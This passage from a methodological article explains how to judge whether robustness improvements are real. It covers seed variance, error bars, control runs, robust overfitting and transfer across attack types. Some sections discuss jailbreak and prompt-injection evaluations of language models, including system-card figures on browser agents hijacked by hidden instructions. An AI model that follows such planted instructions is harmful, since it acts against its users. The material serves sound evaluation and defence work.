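**Attack runs.** Many attacks start from a random point, so a second run can break different items. This variation is often small for image classifiers. The *RobustBench* paper (2020) repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on four networks and found that robust accuracy varied very little. A weak attack can also give stable results, because it can fail in the same way on every run. Searches for jailbreaks or Go strategies may vary much more, as the three poor adversaries in the nine-round KataGo experiment suggest.

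**Training runs.** Training the same network again with a new random seed produces a different model, which may be more or less robust. The interval over items doesn't include this variation, because it treats both models as fixed. Testing the same two models on a million photographs would make the interval very narrow, but wouldn't show how robust they would be if the developer trained them again.

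Repeating the same adversarial training changed robust accuracy only slightly in two published checks. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network five times, and robust accuracy ranged from 52.28% to 52.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. The paper's method averaged 54.91% over five runs, so its gain of 2.3 points is far larger than this variation. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) found a standard deviation of 0.15 points over five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have few training images. If the ReBAT networks vary by a similar amount, their gain of 0.19 points is no larger than the difference we would expect between two runs of the same training.

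Changing only the random seed can cause much larger variation. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. Clean accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. A verification program then tried to prove each network robust on the same 100 images, at a perturbation budget of 0.007 (about 2 pixel levels out of 255). Certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, but its standard deviation was 28.9 points. Since every network was tested on the same images, the choice of images didn't cause this spread.

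Le and Cao point out that this spread is larger than any of the improvements in certified robustness in 11 papers that gave no confidence intervals. The largest of those improvements was 9.85 points. A difference in training weakens this comparison, because Le and Cao's networks were trained in the ordinary way, whereas certified methods usually train or design networks to be easy to verify, which may make the results more consistent. The spread also depends on the budget. It was largest where the verifier could prove about half the images safe, and it fell to 20.5 points at a slightly larger budget. Still, the gap between 0.15 and 28.9 points means that a developer can't assume the variation is small without measuring it.

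Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A developer deciding whether to release one modified model can ignore it, because users will get only that model. A developer who claims that a training method improves robustness has to include it. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs under both the old and new methods, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A 3-point gain from a single pair of runs would then be weak evidence that the method improves robustness, however many photographs the tester used. To separate the effect of the change from this variation, the developer needs control training runs.

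### Error bars for language models

Language models add another source of chance, since the same prompt can get different replies. Miller gives a formula that separates this from the choice of prompts. With *n* prompts, *K* replies per prompt from each model, and average scores for the prompts, the squared standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{n}$$

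The standard error measures the typical size of the chance error, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference. The term ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt, and the two σ² terms measure the randomness of each model's replies. Adding prompts shrinks the contribution of all three terms, but collecting more replies per prompt shrinks only that of the σ² terms. This formula applies to success rates per attempt. If the score is whether any of ten attempts succeeds, the set of ten counts as one reply.

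Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on tests of ordinary ability and found that randomness in the replies usually added more uncertainty than the choice of questions did. On a programming test with 164 questions, the difference between two typical models has to be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, so the relative size of the two sources of noise may be different for jailbreaks.

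Some testers run the whole test several times and report the spread of the scores as the error bar. Wang points out that this leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones. The spread is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a fixed list of old jailbreaks still works, but it is too narrow for a claim about jailbreaks in general. Miller warns that lowering the temperature to make replies less random changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

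The same formula shows how many items a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the 5% significance level, the tester needs

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

In the 1,000-item example, the top bracket is about 0.129, so detecting a true gain of 3 points takes roughly 1,130 items. If the models disagree on 430 items instead of 130, it takes about 3,700. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. A test with 200 forbidden requests will therefore usually miss an improvement of this size, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the change had no effect.

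Testing many changes makes false positives more likely. If a developer tests ten useless changes separately at the 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to more than two models and corrects for the number of comparisons.

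### Related prompts

These calculations assume that the items are independent. Jailbreak prompts that share a template or reword the same request often aren't. The prompts from one template may all stop working at the same time, so 25 of them provide less evidence than 25 unrelated ones.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard approximation for the effective sample size:

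$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 1,000 items are built from 40 templates, with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1. The effective sample size is then 294, and the interval widens from 3.0 ± 2.2 points to 3.0 ± 4.1, which includes zero.

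In a before-and-after comparison, the relevant ρ measures how similar the differences between the two models are within a group. If a template works well on both models, the results in its group are similar, but the differences needn't be. Safety training on particular templates is likely to make the differences within a group similar, because it may change the results for the whole group at once.

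Miller instead calculates the standard error directly from the groups, which avoids having to choose a value for ρ. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times as large as the one calculated without the groups. On a test that translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, it was nearly twice as large. Another option is to resample whole groups many times and measure how much the difference varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this, keeping each question together with its paraphrases. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

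Several replies to one prompt form a group too. Kaur describes a test from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2 in which the model gave five replies to each of 328 prompts. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced a reply more harmful than a fixed refusal, a rate of 1.2% by prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. These figures don't give the rate by reply, because Anthropic didn't say how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Counting those replies as independent trials would also overstate the precision of the result.

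### Rare failures

Chance matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a developer hopes that a change has cut a chat model's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. The tester sends the modified model 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and finds no failures. A model with the old failure rate has a 59% chance of passing this test, and one with the new rate has a 77% chance. Dividing the first probability by the second gives what Kaur calls the likelihood ratio:

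$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520}=0.77$$

A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence either way. If the developer initially thought the two rates equally likely, the perfect score would lower the probability of the old rate only from 50% to about 44%.

Kaur turns this into a formula for the number of prompts. To reduce the odds of the higher failure rate *p* to at most a fraction τ of what they were, compared with a lower rate of *rp*, a test with no failures needs

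$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\!\big[(1-p)/(1-rp)\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{-\ln\tau}{p\,(1-r)}$$

The table shows the results when the lower rate is half the higher one.

| Higher failure rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Prompts to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

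A perfect score on 520 prompts is useful evidence about failures that happen 1% of the time, but not about much rarer ones. It puts a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, whatever the tester believed beforehand.

The formula assumes independent trials with the same probability of failure and a fixed rule for what counts as a failure. Related prompts make a perfect score more likely at any given failure rate, so the tester needs more prompts. A judge that misses real failures has the same effect. The result also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were much more like each other than like the queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble what attackers send.

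Showing that one model fails less often than another usually takes even more data. Kaur estimates that a tester needs 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. With 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%. These figures are for unpaired tests. With pairing, about 1,350 prompts would be enough in the best case, where every prompt that breaks the modified model also breaks the original.

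A large drop in attack success rate can be due to chance if it rests on only a few prompts. Suppose the original model fails on three prompts and the modified model on none. The attack success rate has fallen to zero, but if the two models were equally robust, three differences would all favor the modified model one time in eight, as often as three coin tosses all come up heads. In a one-sided paired test, a change that introduces no new failures has to fix at least five for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

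Better attacks can reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur gives an invented example in which a team of attackers breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptably safe ones 10% of the time. A single failed campaign by this team cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as a perfect score on 4,400 ordinary prompts in the 0.1% case. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because the attackers choose each prompt after seeing the last reply. To estimate the 90%, the team needs a model known to be unsafe, and it can use the original model if that model has the weakness the change should remove. The 10% is harder to estimate but just as important, because if the team also broke acceptably safe models 90% of the time, its failure to break the modified model would be no evidence that the model was safe.

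## Whether the change caused the difference

The paired test on the 1,000 items gives good evidence that the modified model withstands this attack on more images than the original does, but it doesn't show why. Suppose the developer made the modified model by training the original for another 20 passes through the training images, this time with attacked images. The extra passes might have helped even without the attacks. Developers often change other things too, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), the amount of data or the point at which training stops.

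### A control with the same extra training

A control run can separate the effect of the attacked images from the effect of the extra training. The developer trains a second copy of the original model for the same 20 passes, with the same images, learning rate and stopping rule, but without attacking the images. The table gives the number of items right under attack for three possible results.

| | Original | Control | Modified | Gain over the original | Gain over the control |
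|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 450 | 452 | 480 | +30 | +28 |
| Case B | 450 | 478 | 480 | +30 | +2 |
| Case C | 450 | 420 | 480 | +30 | +60 |

Comparing only the original and modified models gives a gain of 30 in every case. That is enough for a developer who only has to decide which of the two to release. It isn't enough for a claim about adversarial training. In case A the attacked images produced nearly the whole gain, while in case B almost any extra training would have done the same. In case C ordinary training would have made the model worse, and the attacked images more than made up for it. In symbols,

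$$s(\text{modified})-s(\text{original})=\underbrace{s(\text{modified})-s(\text{control})}_{\text{attacked images}}+\underbrace{s(\text{control})-s(\text{original})}_{\text{extra training}}$$

One control run isn't enough if results vary between training runs. Suppose the developer repeats both kinds of training with five random seeds. The modified models average 480 items and the controls 472, with a standard deviation of 6 items in each group. The 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to 17 items, which includes zero, so the attacked images may have added nothing.

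The developer also has to decide whether the control should get the same number of training passes or the same compute. With a seven-step PGD attack, each training step takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one, so a control with the same number of passes uses roughly an eighth of the compute. Matching the passes shows what the attacked images add, but the compute has to match to show whether adversarial training uses it better than ordinary training.

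### Networks that lost robustness but gained over the control

Many published comparisons don't control for the effect of additional training. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 software-engineering papers on testing neural networks. Nine of them retrained a network to improve it, and seven of those nine didn't check whether the additional training alone could explain the improvement.

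Ghamizi and colleagues then trained two versions of six published CIFAR-10 networks for 40 more passes over the training data. The control version used the ordinary training images, and the other used the same set with half the images replaced by ones attacked with PGD. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 test images for four of the networks, all of which had already had adversarial training.

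| Network | Before | Control | With attacked images | Change from before | Gain over the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal70 | 66.1% | 68.0% | 68.5% | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| Gowal28 | 63.4% | 53.4% | 58.7% | −4.7 | +5.3 |
| Engstrom | 49.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% | −16.1 | +2.5 |
| Carmon | 59.5% | 6.6% | 16.0% | −43.5 | +9.4 |

Compared with the control, the attacked images helped all four networks, with the largest benefit in the network that lost the most robustness. A before-and-after comparison alone suggests that they helped Gowal70 and harmed the other three. Further training on mostly clean images had undone much of the earlier adversarial training, and the attacked images reduced the loss of robustness.

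For Gowal70, the only network in the table that improved, the control accounts for 1.9 points of the 2.4-point gain. The remaining 0.5 points amount to five images out of 1,000. Ghamizi and colleagues repeated their experiments five times and report a standard deviation of under one point. They consider this small, but it's not small next to a gain of 0.5.

The choice of control also matters. In a third version, Ghamizi and colleagues replaced half the images with copies that had altered colours and geometry. This cut Gowal70's accuracy under attack to 42.3%, so against that control the attacked images would seem to add 26 points. A control should be something the developer might reasonably have done instead, because a poor alternative can make any change look good.

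### Robust overfitting and the stopping point

The length of training can matter more than the training method. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout its 200 passes through the training data. Its test accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after pass 100, when the learning rate dropped. By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, although the network was still improving on attacked training images.

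Rice and colleagues found that longer training lowered accuracy under attack on every dataset they tried, an effect they called robust overfitting. On ImageNet, robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Researchers had become used to training for as long as they could because networks with ordinary training usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get much worse.

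This changed how researchers saw several years of reported progress. TRADES, for example, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, well above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for plain adversarial training. But the TRADES program stopped training just after the learning rate first dropped, close to the peak. Rice and colleagues trained both methods to the end and recorded the peak as well:

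| | Peak during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.9% | 49.4% |

TRADES leads by 7.3 points when its peak is compared with the end of plain training. When both methods are compared at the same stage of training, the gap is less than one point, and which method leads depends on the stage. With the network design and 20-step PGD attack from the TRADES paper, plain training stopped at its peak reached 57.7%, slightly better than the published TRADES result.

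Rice and colleagues concluded that stopping plain adversarial training early could match the gains from virtually all recent improvements to it. They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large parameters, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images, but none was clearly better than stopping early.

### Weight decay and other training settings

Two methods with the same stopping rule may still use different training settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings used by 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. The methods trained for 30 to 300 passes through the training data and used three different values of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step to limit overfitting.

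Pang and colleagues then trained the same network design with each of the three values and plain adversarial training:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Changing this one number raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points but barely changed clean accuracy, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have no reason to suspect the setting mattered. Other settings can also have large effects. On a smaller network, replacing the usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) with Adam, a popular alternative, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 44.0%.

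The same experiments show how weight decay can reverse a comparison between methods. These are accuracies under AutoAttack for one network design, with the other listed settings matched:

| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

TRADES scores about 2 points higher than plain training at either value. But a developer who switched from plain training at 0.0005 to TRADES at 0.0002 would report a loss of 1.3 points, and one who switched from plain training at 0.0002 to TRADES at 0.0005 would report a gain of 5.1. Rice and colleagues found no lead for TRADES under PGD, but in this table, with matched settings and AutoAttack, it appears to have a small one.

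Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with the higher weight decay and compared it with the networks at the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard that used no extra training data. TRADES averaged 53.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while the four newer networks scored between 52.8% and 53.7%, so changing one setting was enough to put the older method ahead. These experiments used only CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues caution that the best values may differ elsewhere.

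They already treated early stopping as a default choice and recommended a standard set of values for later CIFAR-10 studies. In more recent benchmarks, researchers also train the competing methods themselves instead of copying published scores. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained 222 models on seven datasets and scored them all on the same measures, including the gap between training and test performance, which reveals overfitting. It studied probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model stays right when an input changes at random. Earlier papers had proposed special training methods for this but compared them with only a few kinds of adversarial training. In most of the new comparisons, adversarial training did better than the special methods, even though it was designed for worst-case attacks.

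Not every study follows these habits. In the review by Ghamizi and colleagues, 12 of the 30 papers either trained networks without tuning settings such as the learning rate or didn't mention tuning them. A poorly tuned original model leaves more room for improvement, so almost any change can look useful.

### Extra data and ablations

A similar problem arises when a change also adds training data. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for adversarial training. With early stopping in both cases, the robust accuracy of a small network rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. The extra data was the only addition they tested that significantly improved on early stopping alone. Someone who introduced a new training method along with these photographs could easily have credited the method with the 6.5-point gain.

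Ghamizi and colleagues point out that many testing tools generate synthetic inputs and add them to the training set. If the network then improves, the cause may be the tool's choice of inputs or just the larger training set. In their own experiments, they therefore replaced ordinary images with attacked or altered ones, keeping the total the same.

When a developer changes both the method and the data, testing all four combinations shows what each contributed. These robust accuracies are invented:

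| | Original data | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 45% | 51% |
| New method | 47% | 54% |

The full change raises robust accuracy by 9 points, from 45% to 54%. The new method adds 2 points without the extra data and 3 with it, so most of the gain comes from the data. Readers couldn't work this out if a developer published only the first and last figures.

An ablation study applies the same idea to the parts of a single method. TRADES, for example, differs from plain adversarial training in both the loss it uses to make attacked images and the loss it uses to train on them. To make the images, it searches for alterations that move the model's predictions as far as possible from its predictions on the clean image. Zhang and colleagues added a variant, KL-PGD, that makes attacked images this way but trains on them in the plain way. If KL-PGD performs like TRADES, the difference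 probably comes from how the images are made. If it performs like plain training, the training loss is the more likely cause.

### Choosing by the test score

The peak accuracies that Rice and colleagues reported are slightly too high because they used the test images to find each peak. To measure this bias, they set aside 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop training. The small network's robust accuracy on the test images was then 53.1%, only 0.2 points lower than the 53.3% it reached when they chose the stopping point with the test images.

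It can be much larger when the test is small and the developer has many versions to choose from. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a chat model, and every one of 200 forbidden requests has a 30% chance of success on each version. The measured success rates will have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{200}}\approx 3.2\ \text{points}$$

The lowest of ten such rates is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below the true value, so the best-looking version will score around 25%. If the original model also has a true rate of 30% and the developer tests it only once, the comparison will show an improvement of about 5 points on average, even though none of the ten versions is safer. The same happens when a developer tries ten wordings of a safety instruction and reports the best-scoring one.

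Choosing the version on a separate held-out set removes this bias, but only if the developer uses the test requests once. A developer who picks another version after a disappointing test result is using the test requests to choose as well, which brings the bias back.

Leakage between training and test images can also inflate the difference. Seven of the nine retraining papers that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed tested on the same images they had altered for retraining. Leakage made a loss look like a gain for the Carmon network, whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.5% before adversarial fine-tuning guided by neuron coverage, a measure of how many of the network's internal units the inputs activate. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 50.4% on images that had played no part in the fine-tuning, but 62.7% when the fine-tuning and the test used the same original images.

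Fresh test items don't help when the developer chooses which attack to report. In the calendar tests of Gemini, for instance, one attack stopped working while another still succeeded almost every time, and both results would probably reappear on new conversations. The developer has to name the attack in advance or report the results for every attack.

### Successive releases of commercial models

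Developers of commercial language models often publish before-and-after comparisons in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The change in these comparisons is an entire new release. Two system cards that Anthropic published in 2026 give success rates for prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that Google DeepMind tested on Gemini.

The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, compares it with Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results, which include two OpenAI models:

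| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, one attempt | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, within 15 attempts | 20.8% | 20.0% |

All four models were tested on the same benchmark. According to TechFeed, it covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer's interface, with 1,130 attacks. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost no failures left. Anthropic was right to retest Opus 4.8 on the new one, since a score from an earlier card wouldn't have been comparable. But if the attacks were developed on older models, the benchmark has the usual bias of stored attacks.

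Much else changed between the two Claude models. *Claude Opus 5 Security & Safety* (Pignati, 2026) lists gains in coding, computer use, long office tasks, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. A model that keeps better track of its task might ignore a planted instruction even without safety training against such attacks. The OpenAI results show that a newer model doesn't always do much better on this benchmark, but they can't serve as a control because OpenAI's training differed from Anthropic's in many ways.

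In its card, Anthropic calls Opus 5 the most robust model evaluated. On this benchmark, the figures support that claim about the finished models. They wouldn't support the claim that new safety training cut the success rate by nearly two thirds, because the comparison doesn't include a version of Opus 5 without that training.

Whether Opus 4.8 looks like an improvement also depends on which older model it's compared with. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports results from the May 2026 Opus 4.8 card for attacks on a model that operates a web browser. Without additional safeguards, the success rate per attempt was 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat presents this as a generational drop, but Sonnet and Opus are separate product lines, so the comparison changes both the generation and the class of model.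 The same card describes Opus 4.8 as somewhat less robust than its direct predecessor, Opus 4.7, in several settings where the model acts on a user's behalf, including prompt injection.

In the card's tests of Opus 4.8, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.5% when safeguards were switched on. The model was the same in both tests, so the safeguards probably caused the drop, at least for these attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the next card's browser result, a success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. If safeguards were on in that test, the result should be compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8 rather than 31.5%, which makes the apparent progress between the releases much smaller.

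The Opus 5 card has a similar comparison for harmful requests. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat website's system prompt made the model handle these requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. The developer can run tests like these with little compute, because adding or removing instructions and filters doesn't require retraining.

Isolating the effect of safety training takes more work. Training a whole frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, but the developer could copy the model just before its prompt-injection training, give one copy that training, and train the other for the same number of steps on ordinary conversations. Testing both copies, and repeating the experiment with a few seeds, would show how much the safety training contributed. The comparison of Gemini 2.0 with the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 would have needed the same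 kind of control, since the two models belong to different generations. If the experiment is still too expensive at full size, the developer can run it on a smaller model, though the effect may not be the same size in the larger one.

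## Whether the gain extends beyond the attacks tested

Control runs can show that adversarial training caused the 30-item gain in the 1,000-item example, but only for the kind of attack tested. Suppose that attack was PGD with a pixel budget of 8/255. Running PGD for more steps, or designing an adaptive attack with the same budget, makes a stronger attack of the same kind. Rotating a photograph by ten degrees is a different kind of attack. It can change many pixel values by far more than 8 levels, yet a person still recognises the picture. Even a proof that no change within 8/255 alters the model's answer wouldn't cover the rotated photograph.

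### Training against one type of alteration

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against three types of alteration. The first was ℓ∞ noise of up to 4/255. The second was ℓ1 noise, with the total size of all the changes limited to 2,000 pixel levels, which is enough to push seven or eight values across their whole range. The third moved the picture by up to 3 pixels and rotated it by up to 30 degrees.

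The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. In the last two columns, the attacker may use whichever of the two types works on each image.

| Training | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 noise | ℓ∞ noise or rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ noise | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Against ℓ1 noise | 53.4% | 53.1% | – |
| Against rotation | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
| Against both types in the column | – | 61.1% | 65.7% |

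Training against ℓ∞ noise appears to raise robust accuracy by 71 points if ℓ∞ noise is the only attack in the test. The gain is 16.4 points if the attacker may also use ℓ1 noise, and 8.7 if the attacker may also rotate the picture. Whether robustness extends to a new attack also depends on which attack was used in training. The network trained against ℓ1 noise resisted ℓ∞ noise fairly well, but the network trained against rotation had no resistance to it.

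*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which presents a later training method, cautions that some of these accuracies might fall if the attacks were restarted from several random points, though Tramèr and Boneh's paper reports 20 restarts for its gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that resistance to one type can rule out resistance to another. Their setting matches the earlier invented example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. Now add an ℓ1 attacker who may make changes that add up to 2:

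| Classifier relies on | No attack | Every feature shifted by up to 0.04 | Changes adding up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| Strong feature | 90% | 90% | 0% |

The ℓ1 attacker can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but can move the average of the weak features by only 0.0002. Switching to the strong feature therefore protects the classifier from one attack and exposes it to the other. In this setting, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks. The trade-off is less severe on real images. Training against both kinds of noise gave 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between them, 5 points below the 66.2% that Tramèr and Boneh calculated as possible without a trade-off.

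Training a network against both rotations and ℓ∞ noise doesn't necessarily protect it against combinations of them. When the attacker combined a smaller rotation with fainter ℓ∞ noise, the accuracy of the network trained against both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same kind of combination reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

A weak attack of a new type can make robustness seem to transfer when it doesn't. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ noise, and it learned to ignore small changes to pixel values. Larger changes to a few pixels could still fool it, but PGD with ℓ1 or ℓ2 noise rarely found them because it starts from small changes, where the gradient is zero. Attacks that use no gradients broke the network. Testers therefore need to check the strength of each new type of attack separately.

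### Attacks kept out of training

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested networks on six attacks they had not used in training. Some simulate fog or snowfall, and another warps the picture. In each case, the attacker uses gradients to find the most harmful version, for example by adjusting the brightness of each snowflake to best mislead the network.

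Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compared each accuracy with what a network can achieve by training against that very attack. For an attack *A* at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy under }A\text{ at size }\varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training against }A\text{ at size }\varepsilon_k}$$

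A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained against the attack. The table gives results for networks trained against ℓ∞ noise on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Training budget, in pixel levels | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ noise | Average score against the six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
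| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Every adversarially trained network resisted the withheld attacks better than the ordinary one. But raising the training budget from 4 to 32 improved the score against ℓ∞ noise by 16 points while lowering the score against the withheld attacks by 10.5 points. Ordinary errors may explain some of that fall, since clean accuracy dropped too. Kang and colleagues concluded that training with large budgets had fitted the network to ℓ∞ noise at the expense of resistance to other attacks.

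The ℓ∞ test can also miss an improvement. AugMix, a training method that mixes random edits of each picture, raised a ResNet-50's average score against the withheld attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly raised its clean accuracy. The model's score against ℓ∞ noise rose only from 2.7 to 6.1.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version of the benchmark, which uses eight withheld attacks and reports plain accuracy. It also provides eleven other attacks that developers can use for tuning. The table shows three versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with three of the eight attacks listed separately. Wood overlays a pattern like wood grain, JPEG alters the picture in its compressed form, and Kaleidoscope overlays coloured shapes.

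| | Ordinary training | Trained against ℓ∞ noise | Trained against ℓ2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| ℓ∞ noise, 4/255 | 0.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| Average of the eight withheld attacks | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Training against ℓ∞ noise raised accuracy by 38.9 points under that attack but by only 8.4 points on average under the withheld attacks. That average overstates the protection against an attacker who can choose which attack to use, because one who knows about Kaleidoscope has little reason to use any other.

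The average also depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training, and the ℓ2-trained network here averages 3.9 points higher. That whole lead comes from the JPEG attack. Across the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2-trained one 10.2%.

Adversarial training isn't the only way to do well on this benchmark. DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, averaged 27.7% accuracy against the withheld attacks. An adversarially trained vision transformer averaged 25.8%, although it was far more accurate than DINOv2 under ℓ∞ noise. Kaufmann and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness to unforeseen attacks is distinct from robustness to ℓ∞ noise.

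### Random alterations

Sensor noise and poor transmission alter pictures without any attacker. Probabilistic robustness measures how a model copes with this. For an image *x* with label *y* and random alterations δ no larger than γ, it is

$$\text{PR}(x,\gamma)=\Pr_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\gamma}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

If no alteration within the limit γ can fool the model, random alterations within that limit can't fool it either. But a model that withstands random alterations can still be fooled, because the few alterations that fool it may almost never come up at random. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network stayed right 97.6% of the time when random noise changed each pixel value by up to 0.03, or about 8 levels, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. Training on images with random noise raised the random-noise figure to 99.1% but left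 accuracy under AutoAttack at zero. PGD adversarial training raised the random-noise figure to 99.6% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.3%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may make methods aimed specifically at random alterations largely unnecessary in practice. Their score counts only images that the model got right before the noise was added. The last two columns below show this score multiplied by clean accuracy, which gives a share of all test images.

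| Training | Clean accuracy | Stays right, noise 0.03 | Stays right, noise 0.12 | Right out of all images, noise 0.03 | Right out of all images, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Random uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Random Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
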